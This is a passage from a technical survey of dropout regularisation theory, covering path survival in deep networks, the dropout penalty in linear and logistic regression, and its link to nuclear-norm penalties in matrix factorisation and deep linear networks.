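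The guarantee covers only networks with the masks on, not the full network, and only the removal of connections. The lower bound from the output should also hold for independently removed units in the last hidden layer, since their contributions to the output are also removed independently, but the construction would need a separate proof for units.

### When no path is left

If the masks remove every path from input to output, the network computes a constant, which cannot approximate to within ε any target that varies by more than 2ε. If removing some set of k connections would disconnect the input from the output, the masks remove all of them with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so k must be large enough to keep this probability below δ. At q = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, seven connections are enough, far fewer than are needed for accuracy.

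Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, studied how often all paths disappear in deep networks. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, asks whether a path crosses a randomly damaged medium. Their networks have L hidden layers of m units, each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. When the masks remove hidden units, a path survives unless some layer loses all its units, so its probability is exactly

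(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)ᴸ.

| Units per layer | Half removed, 100 layers | Half removed, 1,000 layers | A tenth removed, 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.38 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The critical width is log L / log(1/(1 − q)), which is log₂ L when dropout removes half the units. As the depth L grows, the probability that some path survives tends to 1 if the width grows faster than log L and to 0 if it grows more slowly. At the critical width, the probability tends to 1/e, or about 0.37.

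Removing connections is harder to analyse than removing units, because a cut can run across several layers. With two units in every layer, ten hidden layers and q = 1/2, a path survives with probability 0.17. Counting only the cases where all four connections between two neighbouring layers disappear would give an estimate of 0.49. If the masks remove units instead, a path survives with probability 0.06. For connections, Devlin and Sanders proved that the critical width lies between √(log L / log(1/(1 − q))) and twice that value, so it grows only like the square root of log L.

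The effect on training is clearest in networks whose units add no constants and whose activation functions are zero at 0. Without a path, such a network outputs zero whatever its weights are, so every derivative is zero and the step changes nothing. With five units in each of 100 layers and half the units removed, about 96% of the steps are wasted in this way. Devlin and Sanders proved that the average distance between the final and the starting weights is at most

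C · (probability of a path) · (sum of the learning rates),

where C bounds the average size of the derivatives for all the network sizes considered. At a fixed width, the probability of a path shrinks exponentially with depth. With a constant learning rate, the number of steps must therefore grow exponentially with depth for the weights to move a fixed distance. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, where t counts the steps, the number must grow doubly exponentially. This is a minimum, and taking that many steps doesn't guarantee that the network learns anything. The bound applies to removed units and removed connections, each with its own path probability. It is compatible with the convergence proof of Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2025), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Dropout Algorithms for Neural Networks*, which fixes the network and lets the number of steps grow without limit.

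When units do add constants, a training step with no path from input to output can still change the weights, but the change doesn't depend on the inputs, so the network is learning the best constant prediction. Devlin and Sanders argue that this also harms training in deep, narrow networks, but they prove it only for a modified algorithm that skips such steps.

Most networks are much wider than the critical width. Even for a network with a million layers and half its units removed, the critical width is only about 20 units per layer, and a residual network still passes its input on when a layer loses all its units. Devlin and Sanders leave open whether practical networks ever come close enough to the critical width for the effect to be measurable.

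## The dropout penalty in linear and logistic regression

The approximation theorems use weights chosen by hand, whereas training searches for weights that make the dropout objective small. The most complete formulas for this objective are for linear and logistic regression, which have no hidden layer. Both models compute a single weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … of the input features x₁, x₂, …, and the dropout mask removes features. The same formulas describe the output layer of a deeper network that masks its last hidden layer, with the lower layers held fixed and the hidden units' outputs as the features.

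### Linear regression

Linear regression uses z itself as the prediction and the squared loss. Let z̃ be the sum under one mask. Its average over masks is z, and its variance is λ Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ². By the identity for the squared error, the dropout objective is

average of (z − y)² + λ Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ²

where sⱼ, the second moment of feature j, is the average of xⱼ² over the training inputs. Srivastava and colleagues derived the same formula.

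Ridge regression adds the L2 penalty κ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the squared loss, where the user chooses the constant κ. Dropout in linear regression adds the same penalty, except that it multiplies each squared weight by the second moment sⱼ of its feature. Dividing every feature by √sⱼ first makes the two methods equivalent.

The minimiser has a closed form, which Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, write out for infinite data. With S the second-moment matrix of the inputs, D its diagonal part and b the average of yx, it is

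w = (S + λD)⁻¹b.

Ridge regression uses κ times the identity matrix in place of λD. When the features are uncorrelated, in the sense that S = D, dropout multiplies every least-squares weight by 1/(1 + λ) = q, while ridge regression multiplies the weight of feature j by sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ). With κ = 0.1, ridge regression keeps 91% of the weight of a feature with second moment 1 and 29% of the weight of a feature with second moment 0.04. Dropout with q = 0.9 keeps 90% of both.

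For the same reason, changing a feature's units from metres to centimetres does not change the predictions of a model with the dropout penalty, but adding a constant to the feature does. Srivastava and colleagues describe the scale factor as the feature's standard deviation, which is correct only if the feature averages zero. A feature that takes the values 99 and 101 has a standard deviation of 1 but a second moment of 10,001, so the penalty on its weight is far larger than it would be if the scale factor were the standard deviation. The penalty is large because dropout replaces the feature with 0, which is far from any value it normally takes.

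Dropout shrinks the weights of correlated features less. If k features are identical, it multiplies their combined weight by k/(k + λ). For two copies and λ = 1 this factor is 2/3, which is why the minimiser in the earlier two-unit example gave an output of 2 for a target of 3.

The penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, because it is an average over examples, like the loss. With a fixed dropout rate, even infinite data would leave the weights at the ridge solution instead of the best linear predictor. Blanchet and colleagues therefore suggest a dropout rate that falls in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) found that the relationship between the random training steps and the ridge solution is subtler than the averaged objective suggests.

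### A penalty that ignores the labels

Logistic regression belongs to a family known as generalised linear models. Such a model assigns to the target y the probability (or probability density)

h(y) · exp(yz − A(z)),

where h does not depend on the weights. The log-partition function A is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. It is z²/2 for linear regression with noise of variance 1, log(1 + eᶻ) for logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, and eᶻ for Poisson regression, which predicts counts.

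The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, A(z) − yz − log h(y). Masking replaces z with z̃, and averaging over masks turns yz̃ back into yz. Only A changes. As Wager, Wang and Liang showed in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, the dropout penalty for one example is therefore

(average of A(z̃) over masks) − A(z).

The penalty does not depend on the target y, unlike the ReLU unit's penalty of 4 − y in the earlier example. It is also never negative, by Jensen's inequality, because A is convex: its second derivative A″(z) is the variance of y under the model.

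Therefore, the label with the lowest average loss under the masks also has the lowest loss without them, which extends the earlier result for logistic and softmax outputs to the whole family.

Unlabelled inputs can therefore also help to estimate the penalty. Wager and colleagues tested this in 2013 on six document classification tasks, using an approximate form of the penalty. Dropout was more accurate than an L2 penalty on all six. Adding unlabelled documents raised accuracy further on five, for example from 88.70% to 89.21% on a set of film reviews. It lowered accuracy on the sixth, from 81.23% to 80.33%.

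Blanchet and colleagues used the convexity of A to prove something stronger than non-negativity. Suppose an adversary multiplies each feature by an independent random factor between 0 and 1/q with mean 1. Of all such choices, the dropout mask gives the largest average loss at every setting of the weights. This is because any factor between 0 and 1/q is a weighted average of those two extremes, and replacing it with a random draw from the extremes with the same mean can only raise the average of a convex function. Training with dropout thus minimises the worst-case loss under this kind of noise. It is less clear that this is the right adversary, and they acknowledge that the distributions produced by distorting the training data this way generally do not include the true distribution of new data.

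### The quadratic approximation

The exact penalty averages over all 2ᵈ masks of the d features, which is rarely practical. Wager and colleagues expanded A around z up to second order. The first-order term averages to zero, because z̃ averages z, and the second-order term gives

penalty ≈ ½ A″(z) · λ Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

Their paper has an extra factor of ½ in the variance of z̃, but the penalty formula that follows is correct. For linear regression, A″ is 1 everywhere, so the formula is exact. The formula's factor of ½ appears because the loss in this family is half the squared error.

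Averaged over the training examples, the approximation becomes ½ λ Σⱼ Iⱼwⱼ², where Iⱼ is the average of A″(z)xⱼ². This has the form of an L2 penalty with a separate coefficient for each weight. Iⱼ is the second derivative of the full model's training loss with respect to wⱼ, so the penalty is larger for weights to which the loss is more sensitive. At the weights that fit best given infinite data, Iⱼ is an estimate of the jth diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how precisely the data determine each weight. To this approximation, dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty applied after dividing each feature by the square root of its Fisher information. Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary L2 penalty, the Iⱼ change with the weights, except in linear regression.

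The training algorithm AdaGrad uses a related scaling, taking smaller steps for weights whose past derivatives were large. Wager and colleagues showed that if each training step minimises a linearised loss plus the quadratic dropout penalty around the current weights, the step divides each derivative by an accumulated estimate of Fisher information. AdaGrad instead divides by the square root of such an estimate.

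### Rare but informative features

In logistic regression A″(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0, where both classes are equally likely, and falls to 0.10 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. An example contributes to the coefficient Iⱼ only if feature j is nonzero in it, and it contributes little if the prediction is confident. A large weight therefore adds little to the dropout penalty if its feature is usually absent and leads to a confident prediction when present, such as a rare word that makes clear whether a review is favourable. An L2 penalty depends only on the weight's size.

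Wager and colleagues note in a footnote that dropout favors a rare, informative feature only if the model makes a confident prediction whenever that feature is active, which usually requires other features that support the same label.

Their simulation included such features. It had 50 useful features in five groups of ten, and the features in a group were always active together and with the same sign. Each useful feature was active in 4% of examples. The 1,000 nuisance features were always active and unrelated to the label. All features had the same second moment on average, so the comparison separates the effect of confident predictions from the scaling effect in linear regression. Only 15 of the 75 training examples contained any useful feature. Wager and colleagues set both penalties to roughly their best values, which for dropout meant removing 90% of the features, and averaged the results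 over 100 runs.

| Test examples | L2 penalty | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| With useful features active | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The overall difference is small, as expected, because 80% of the examples contain no information about their label and no method can do better than 0.5 on those. The gain on the other 20% is clear, given a sampling error of at most 0.01. The simulation shows that the predicted advantage appears on some data, but it gives little evidence about how often real data look like this.

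### Where the approximation fails

For logistic regression with a single feature x = 1 and q = 1/2, the mask makes z̃ either 0 or 2w, so the exact penalty is ½[A(0) + A(2w)] − A(w). The approximation is ½w²σ(w)(1 − σ(w)).

| Weight w | Exact penalty | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 |

The approximation is very accurate at weight 1, but at weight 10 it is too small by a factor of about 150. It peaks at 0.22 near w = 2.4 and then falls towards zero, while the exact penalty keeps rising towards ½ log 2. The approximation depends on A only through its curvature at z. At z = 10, A is almost straight, so the approximation misses the effect of the mask removing the feature, which moves z̃ to 0, where A curves most.

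Wager and colleagues had reported that the approximation is generally very accurate but tends to underestimate the penalty for confident predictions. On a text task with 22,000 features and 1,000 examples, it followed the exact penalty through most of training and became slightly less accurate as the model's predictions grew very confident.

The error is at most about 0.017 times the average of |z̃ − z|³, by the earlier bound on the second derivative of σ. The approximation is therefore reliable when many features each contribute a little to z, so that a typical mask changes z only slightly. It is unreliable when a few features account for most of the prediction, which is also when the argument about rare features would be most interesting.

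Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, objected more broadly that the whole Taylor series diverges and that comparisons between dropout and L2 based on it are ill-founded. Schluter is right that a mask can move z arbitrarily far, but wrong that the series converges only if the mask moves z by less than 2π. The function log(1 + eᶻ) has its nearest singularities at ±πi, so the series around z converges for any move smaller than √(z² + π²). In the example at weight 10, both masks move z by 10, which is within the limit of about 10.5. The quadratic approximation is useless there even though the series converges, so divergence does not cause the failure.

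### The exact shape of the penalty

Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression. They proved that if only one weight wᵢ is nonzero, the penalty never exceeds

(1 − q) · log 2 · (probability that xᵢ is not zero),

and that it approaches this limit as the weight grows. When the mask removes the only feature in use, the model is left with z̃ = 0 and a loss of log 2, however large the weight was. An L2 penalty would grow without limit.

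This bound shrinks in proportion to how often the feature is active, so it supports the conclusion about rare features without any approximation. It also corrects the approximation's dependence on the dropout rate 1 − q. The quadratic formula is proportional to λ, which tends to infinity as the rate approaches 1, whereas the bound is proportional to the rate. At q = 0.1, λ is 9 and the bound is at most 0.62.

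With all weights at zero, the logistic loss is log 2 (about 0.69) and the penalty is zero, so the penalty at the minimiser of the dropout objective is at most log 2.

With two features the penalty has a stranger shape. The following values are for the input (1, 1) and q = 1/2.

| w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squared weights | Exact dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.173 |
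| 5 | −5 | 50 | 2.153 |

Raising w₂ from 0 to 5 halves the penalty, because the prediction collapses only when the mask removes both features, which happens a quarter of the time. Helmbold and Long proved that when q = 1/2 and both features and one weight are positive, the penalty always falls at first as the other weight increases from zero, so it is not monotone in the size of the weights. The penalty stays bounded even with large weights on several features, as long as their contributions wⱼxⱼ never have opposite signs.

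Contributions of opposite sign have the reverse effect. Removing either feature leaves the other with nothing to offset it, so the model makes an extreme prediction it would not make with both. In the last row of the table, the penalty is already three times log 2. Helmbold and Long proved that if even one possible input gives two contributions of opposite sign, the penalty grows without bound as both weights are scaled up.

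The penalty is not convex. For the input (1, −1), the weights (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a penalty of 0.347. A convex function with these values could be at most 0.347 at their midpoint (5, 5), but the penalty there is 2.153. Helmbold and Long conclude that no convex function can approximate the penalty to within any constant factor.

The dropout objective as a whole is nevertheless convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. For each mask, the masked model's loss is a convex function of the weights, and the objective is an average of these losses, which is also convex. The penalty can be non-convex because it is the objective minus the full model's loss, and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex.

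### When the minimum exists

L2-penalised logistic regression always has exactly one minimiser, but with dropout this depends on the data. For labels of +1 and −1 and finitely many possible inputs, Helmbold and Long proved that the dropout objective has a unique minimiser if and only if every feature sometimes has the same sign as the label and sometimes the opposite sign.

If a feature never disagrees with the label, increasing its weight lowers the loss whenever the feature is present and has no effect otherwise. This holds under every mask, so the weight can grow without bound. If instead each feature agrees with the label on some examples and disagrees on others, a huge weight of either sign on feature i gives a very large loss on some example when every other feature is dropped. With d features, each kept with probability q, this mask has probability q(1 − q)ᵈ⁻¹. The proof uses only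 these masks, so it shows that the minimiser exists but gives no useful bound on its size when there are many features.

The condition fails easily in text data. A word that occurs in a single training document always agrees or always disagrees with the label, so the dropout objective has no minimiser. The simulation of Wager and colleagues probably violates the condition too. Each useful feature was active in only three of the 75 training examples, and by a rough calculation all three agree with the label about two-thirds of the time. With five groups of features, almost every run would have at least one group where this happens. The trained weights would then depend partly on when the optimiser stopped.

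### Data that favour one penalty or the other

A fair comparison of dropout with L2 has to rule out that one of them just regularises more strongly. Helmbold and Long did this with pairs of data sources, keeping the dropout rate and the L2 strength the same for both sources in a pair. Dropout does much better on one source, and L2 does much better on the other. In the pair below, all labels are +1, the L2 penalty is (κ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ², and the error is the share of the source that the minimiser misclassifies.

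| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probabilities | Error with L2 | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1), (1.1, −1), (−1, 1.1) | 1/3 each | 0 if κ is at most 1/50 | at least 1/3 if the rate is at least 1/3 |
| (1, 0), (−0.001, 1), (0.1, −1) | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | at least 1/7 if κ is between 1/100 and 1 | 0 if the rate is at most 1/2 |

On the source that favours L2, equal weights classify every input correctly. But when the mask removes x₁, two of the three inputs are left with only x₂ = −1 and the label +1. This pushes w₂ down so far that the dropout minimiser misclassifies (−1, 1.1).

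On the source that favours dropout, classifying (0.1, −1) correctly requires w₁ to be more than ten times w₂. The feature x₁ almost always has the right sign, and its value is only −0.001 when the sign is wrong, so the dropout objective allows w₁ to become very large. Under the L2 penalty, such a large weight is not optimal. The results for both sources hold when the dropout rate is between 1/3 and 1/2 and κ is between 1/100 and 1/50. The labels are all positive only for convenience, since reversing the signs of both the input and the label in half the examples would change nothing.

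Helmbold and Long also constructed high-dimensional data distributions. In one, a single feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while a majority vote over the other features is always correct, although each of them alone is only slightly better than chance. When q = 1/2 and the number of features d is even and greater than 125, the dropout minimiser misclassifies at least 10% of the data. An L2 penalty with κ at most 1/(30d) gives no errors.

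In the opposite construction, one feature is nearly perfect but has very small values, and the others are large and unreliable. Dropout follows the small feature, while L2 misclassifies at least 30% of the data. However, the theorem for dropout requires that, with 100 features, the small one be wrong at most about once in 10²³⁴ examples. That is far more reliable than is plausible in real data, so the theorem gives little indication of how large dropout's advantage would be for a feature that is merely very good.

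These examples also give a precise meaning to co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long define two weights as co-adapted if each alone makes the loss higher than using neither, but both together make it lower. One of their sources consists almost entirely of the inputs (10, 9) with label +1 and (9, 10) with label −1, so a good classifier has to subtract one feature from the other. Numerically, the L2 minimiser has weights of about (2.8, −2.75) and a loss of 0.06. With either weight alone, the loss would be about 15 or 8. The dropout minimiser has two small positive weights, is not co-adapted, and misclassifies the second of these inputs, which makes up 32% of the data. In this setting dropout does discourage co-adaptation, at a considerable cost in accuracy. (The later work by Helmbold and Long that points the other way concerns deeper networks.)

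The dropout penalty does not depend on the labels, so it remains the same function of the weights if every label in this source becomes +1. Both weights should now be large and positive. The penalty barely discourages this combination and is still below 0.4 at weights (30, 30). Dropout therefore does better than L2 on the relabelled data.

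## The dropout penalty in matrix factorisation and linear networks

A linear network with a hidden layer computes only linear functions, as linear regression does, but dropout on its hidden units gives a different penalty from dropout on its inputs. If the network has several outputs, the hidden-unit penalty can lower the rank of the matrix that the network computes, whereas the ridge-like penalty of linear regression only shrinks the matrix.

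### One masked hidden layer

Let vⱼ be the vector of weights into hidden unit j and uⱼ the vector of weights out of it. The unit outputs vⱼ · x and so adds (vⱼ · x)uⱼ to the network's output. The full network computes Wx, where W = UVᵀ and the matrices U and V have columns uⱼ and vⱼ. With the squared loss, the dropout penalty at an input x is the variance of the masked output, λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²(vⱼ · x)².

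Now suppose that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ] is the identity. The square of each feature then averages 1, and the product of two different features averages 0. The average of (vⱼ · x)² is therefore ‖vⱼ‖², and the dropout penalty becomes

λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖².

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) derived this formula in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* and noted that it is λ times the square of the path norm. The path norm is the square root of the sum, over all input-to-output paths, of the product of the squared weights along each path. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty limits only the products ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖, not the size of either weight matrix.

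Isotropic inputs also simplify the loss. If the target is Mx for some matrix M, the average squared error is ‖M − W‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of M and W. Training the network then amounts to matrix factorisation, which approximates a given matrix by a product UVᵀ of two matrices with m columns each. Recommender systems, for example, use it on tables of users and films.

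The same penalty had already appeared in matrix factorisation. In *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) removed random columns of U together with the matching columns of V. They proved that the average loss over masks is ‖M − UVᵀ‖² plus the penalty above, for every U and V and every keep probability. The result needs no assumption about inputs because M is given directly.

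### The cheapest weights for a given matrix

Many pairs U and V have the same product UVᵀ. For example, (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ for any rotation matrix Q. These pairs have the same loss but can have different dropout penalties, so a minimiser of the dropout objective must have the smallest penalty among all pairs with the same product. The induced penalty of a function is the smallest dropout penalty among all weight settings that compute it.

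The formula for the dropout penalty uses singular values. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of terms σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where the aᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the bᵢ, and the σᵢ are positive numbers called the singular values of W. The rank of W is the number of singular values, and the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is their sum.

Write cⱼ for the product ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σⱼ cⱼ² is at least (Σⱼ cⱼ)²/m, with equality only if all the cⱼ are equal. Also, unit j contributes the matrix uⱼvⱼᵀ to W, and the only singular value of this matrix is cⱼ. The nuclear norm obeys the triangle inequality, so Σⱼ cⱼ is at least ‖W‖∗. Together, these inequalities show that the penalty is at least

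(λ/m) ‖W‖∗².

Mianjy and colleagues proved that some pair U and V reaches this bound whenever the rank of W is at most m. The construction starts with the columns √σᵢ aᵢ for U and √σᵢ bᵢ for V, and adds columns of zeros if there are fewer than m. In each matrix the squared column lengths add up to ‖W‖∗. A suitable rotation Q spreads this total evenly, so that every column of UQ and VQ has squared length ‖W‖∗/m. The first column of Q combines all the original columns with the same weight, 1/√m, which gives the first columns of UQ and VQ this squared length. The other columns of Q come from repeating this step on the remaining m − 1 dimensions.

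The induced penalty for one masked hidden layer is therefore exactly (λ/m)‖W‖∗². Every minimiser of the dropout objective must also be equalised, meaning all its units have the same norm product. Otherwise, an equalised pair of factors would compute the same matrix with the same loss and a lower penalty.

Take W = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with m = 2 and q = 1/2, so that λ = 1. The obvious factorisation gives one unit to each diagonal entry. The norm products are 3 and 1, and the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. The equalised factorisation uses

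u₁ = v₁ = (√3, 1)/√2 and u₂ = v₂ = (√3, −1)/√2.

These weights also multiply to diag(3, 1), but both norm products are 2, so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. This matches the formula, ‖W‖∗²/2 = 4²/2 = 8.

### How the minimiser loses rank

Suppose now that diag(3, 1) is the target M, and that training can choose any W. The dropout objective, with the cheapest weights for each W, is ‖M − W‖² + (λ/m)‖W‖∗². The best W has the same vectors aᵢ and bᵢ as M, so here it is diagonal. For W = diag(a, b) with a and b at least zero, the objective is

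(3 − a)² + (1 − b)² + ½(a + b)².

At a = 2 and b = 0, the derivatives for a and b are both −2 + 2 = 0. The function is convex, so this is its minimum. The minimiser is diag(2, 0), which has rank 1, although the target has rank 2. The objective there is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, compared with 8 for fitting the target exactly. Up to rescaling, both units have the same weights, u = v = (1, 0).

The same calculation works for any matrix M. Each singular value of the minimiser equals the corresponding singular value of M minus (λ/m)S, or zero if that difference is negative, where S is the sum of the minimiser's singular values. When ρ of the minimiser's singular values are nonzero, the amount subtracted is λ/(m + λρ) times the sum of the ρ largest singular values of M. Cavazza and colleagues gave this closed form for the squared nuclear norm, and Mianjy and colleagues proved that it describes the minimisers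 of dropout at any fixed width and keep probability.

The table gives the minimiser for the target diag(3, 1) in several models, all with isotropic inputs and q = 1/2.

| Model | Minimiser | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, inputs masked | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 2 hidden units masked | diag(2, 0) | 1 |
| 3 hidden units masked | diag(2.2, 0.2) | 2 |
| 20 hidden units masked | diag(2.82, 0.82) | 2 |

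Without a hidden layer, the ridge penalty halves both singular values, and Arora and colleagues note that such a penalty is not enough to control rank. With a hidden layer, the rank can fall, but the two-unit example is exactly on the boundary. With three units the rank stays at 2, and with 20 the minimiser is close to the target.

The amount subtracted is proportional to M, so multiplying the target by ten also multiplies the solution by ten. An ordinary nuclear norm penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that penalising the nuclear norm raised to any power of at least one gives a solution of the same form, and only the amount subtracted differs. Dropout should therefore perform like any other nuclear norm method once the penalty strength is tuned.

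Their tests on three recommendation data sets mostly agree with this. The scores below measure how well each method ranks the items a user later chose, and higher is better.

| Method | MovieLens | Netflix | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation with dropout | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| Ordinary nuclear norm penalty | 0.392 | 0.365 | 0.279 |
| Linear model with the penalty from input masking | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.387 |

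The difference between the first two methods on the Million Song data doesn't fit the theory and may come from tuning. The model without a low-rank factorisation did best on all three datasets. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the nuclear norm methods to the fact that they keep the singular vectors of the data and can only shrink the singular values.

The formulas describe the global minimum, but the dropout objective is not convex in U and V, so training might end up elsewhere. For the special case of a network that has to reproduce its input-output matrix with U = V, Mianjy and colleagues proved that every local minimum is equalised, and that every local minimum is global if λ is small enough. For diag(3, 1) and two units, their condition is λ < 1, or equivalently q > 1/2. They also ran experiments in 2018 on networks with separate U and V, 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either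 20 or 80 hidden units. Dropout training approached the predicted minimum, and the differences between the units' norm products shrank to zero, faster for larger λ.

### Width and the convex envelope

At a fixed dropout rate, widening the network can bring the penalty for any matrix arbitrarily close to zero. Cavazza and colleagues showed this by repeatedly splitting every unit into two equal copies, which halves the penalty each time. If the width is unrestricted, dropout therefore does not favour low rank.

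They fixed this by increasing the dropout rate with the width m, so that λ = m(1 − p)/p for a constant p. The factor m then cancels the 1/m in the induced penalty. With p = 0.9, this rule keeps 47% of the units when there are 10 and 5% when there are 160. They tested it on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10 with added noise. Dropout with a fixed keep probability of 0.9 had little effect on the rank, whereas the adjusted rate recovered a rank of 10.

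For the adjusted rate, Cavazza and colleagues proved that the squared nuclear norm, times (1 − p)/p, is the convex envelope of the induced penalty, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. This is weaker than equality, because a function can lie well above its envelope, but it was enough for them to show that the minimiser of the dropout objective, with the width free, also minimises the objective with the squared nuclear norm. The equalisation theorem of Mianjy and colleagues showed that the penalty equals its envelope at every fixed width, without adjusting the dropout rate.

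### Several masked layers

Mianjy and Arora extended the analysis to deep linear networks in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*. With independent masks on every hidden layer, the dropout penalty has one term for each non-empty set of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, each layer has a term with factor λ, and the pair has a term with factor λ². The pair's term is the squared path norm if the inputs are isotropic.

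Applying the two inequalities to each term shows that the penalty is at least ν‖W‖∗², where

ν = (1 + λ/m₁)(1 + λ/m₂)⋯ − 1

and m₁, m₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. One layer of ten units at q = 1/2 gives ν = 0.1, and ten such layers give 1.1¹⁰ − 1 = 1.59, so depth strengthens the penalty and width weakens it.

Mianjy and Arora proved that ν‖W‖∗² is the convex envelope of the induced penalty for any depth and any widths. They also proved that the two are equal if W has rank 1, but left open whether they are equal for other matrices. The two can differ. For example, if a network has two hidden layers of two units each, q = 1/2, and W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, then ν = 1.25 and ‖W‖∗² = 4, so the envelope is 5. But the smallest possible penalty is 6, which the network reaches if all three weight matrices are the identity. The two single-layer terms are 2 each, the same as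 in the bound, but the term for the pair of layers is at least 2, compared with 1 in the bound.

The envelope is lower because the identity is the average of diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2). Each of these matrices has rank 1 and an induced penalty of 1.25 × 4 = 5, so a convex function that never exceeds the induced penalty is at most 5 at the identity. In general, with two or more masked layers, the envelope equals the induced penalty only if the outgoing weight vectors of all units in the last hidden layer are parallel, so the two differ for every matrix of rank 2 or more.

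The minimiser of the dropout objective is still known when it has rank 1. For isotropic inputs, Mianjy and Arora proved that it has rank 1 if the second singular value of M is at most ν/(1 + ν) times the largest. Its only nonzero singular value is then the largest singular value of M divided by 1 + ν. For the target M = diag(3, 1) and two hidden layers of two units each, the minimiser is diag(1.33, 0).

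Their experiments with deep linear networks are consistent with this picture. Higher dropout rates led to lower rank, but training didn't shrink all the surviving singular values by the same amount, as an exact squared nuclear norm would require. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) reports that higher dropout rates also lowered the numerical rank of the activations in a deep linear network and in a ResNet, a nonlinear network that classifies photographs. These theorems don't cover the ResNet.

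### Without isotropic inputs

Let C be the second-moment matrix of the inputs. The average of (vⱼ · x)² is then vⱼᵀCvⱼ, which is the squared length of C^½vⱼ. The derivation goes through as before with C^½V in place of V, and the induced penalty for one hidden layer becomes

(λ/m) ‖WC^½‖∗².

Mianjy and Arora therefore regard isotropy as no real restriction, since one can absorb C^½ into the first weight matrix. The algebra is correct, but the penalty then applies to WC^½ instead of W. If C is computed from the n training inputs, ‖WC^½‖∗ is the nuclear norm of the matrix of the network's predictions on the training set, divided by √n. As in linear regression, a large weight on a feature with small values adds little to the penalty, so the penalty limits the predictions on the training data rather than the weights.

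The consequences are clearest for a network with a single output. Let z be the full network's output at some input and cⱼ the contribution of unit j, so that the cⱼ add up to z. The variance over masks is λ Σⱼ cⱼ², which is at least λz²/m, with equality if every unit contributes z/m. Identical units achieve this at every input at once. No assumption about the inputs is necessary, and the dropout objective, with the cheapest weights, is

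average of (z − y)² + (λ/m) · average of z².

With z = w · x and b the average of yx, setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + λ/m)Cw = b. Without dropout, the equation is Cw = b, so dropout only divides the least-squares solution by 1 + λ/m. For ten hidden units and q = 1/2, this divides every prediction by 1.1. Masking the inputs instead of the hidden units generally changes the direction of w as well as its length.

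In a deep network with a single output, W has only one row and therefore rank 1. The equality for rank-1 matrices then holds, so dropout training divides every prediction by 1 + ν. With ten hidden layers of ten units each and q = 1/2, this factor is about 2.6.

The published versions of this factor differ. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* gives the solution as b/(1 + ν), which is correct only for isotropic inputs, because the paper's general theorem implies an additional factor C⁻¹. Arora and colleagues' 2020 version has 1 + ν/n in place of 1 + ν. In dropout training, the loss and the penalty come from the same average over examples, so the factor is 1 + ν. The factor 1 + ν/n would be right if the loss were a sum over the n examples and the second-moment matrix an average. For ν = 0.1 and n = 1,000, 1 + ν is 1.1 and 1 + ν/n is 1.0001.

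Arora and colleagues conclude that the rescaling is not useful in any meaningful way. When the network has more input features than training examples, so that least squares can fit any labels exactly, including random ones, the network trained with dropout outputs every training label divided by 1.1. It has still memorised the labels, and its mean squared error on them is less than 1% of their mean square. Rescaling also leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged, so a classifier that uses the sign makes the same decisions. Shrinking can somewhat reduce the error of a noisy estimate, but it does not favour one least-squares solution over another.

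With isotropic inputs, the penalty for a single output is (λ/m)‖w‖², so a small penalty implies small weights, and there are long-established bounds on the error of linear models with small weights on new data. This is why Arora and colleagues say in the 2021 version that dropout gives two-layer linear networks no useful control unless the inputs satisfy some such condition. The training inputs cannot be isotropic when there are fewer examples than features, which is when control matters most. Their second-moment matrix then has rank at most n, the number of examples, so it cannot be the identity even if the inputs come from an isotropic distribution.

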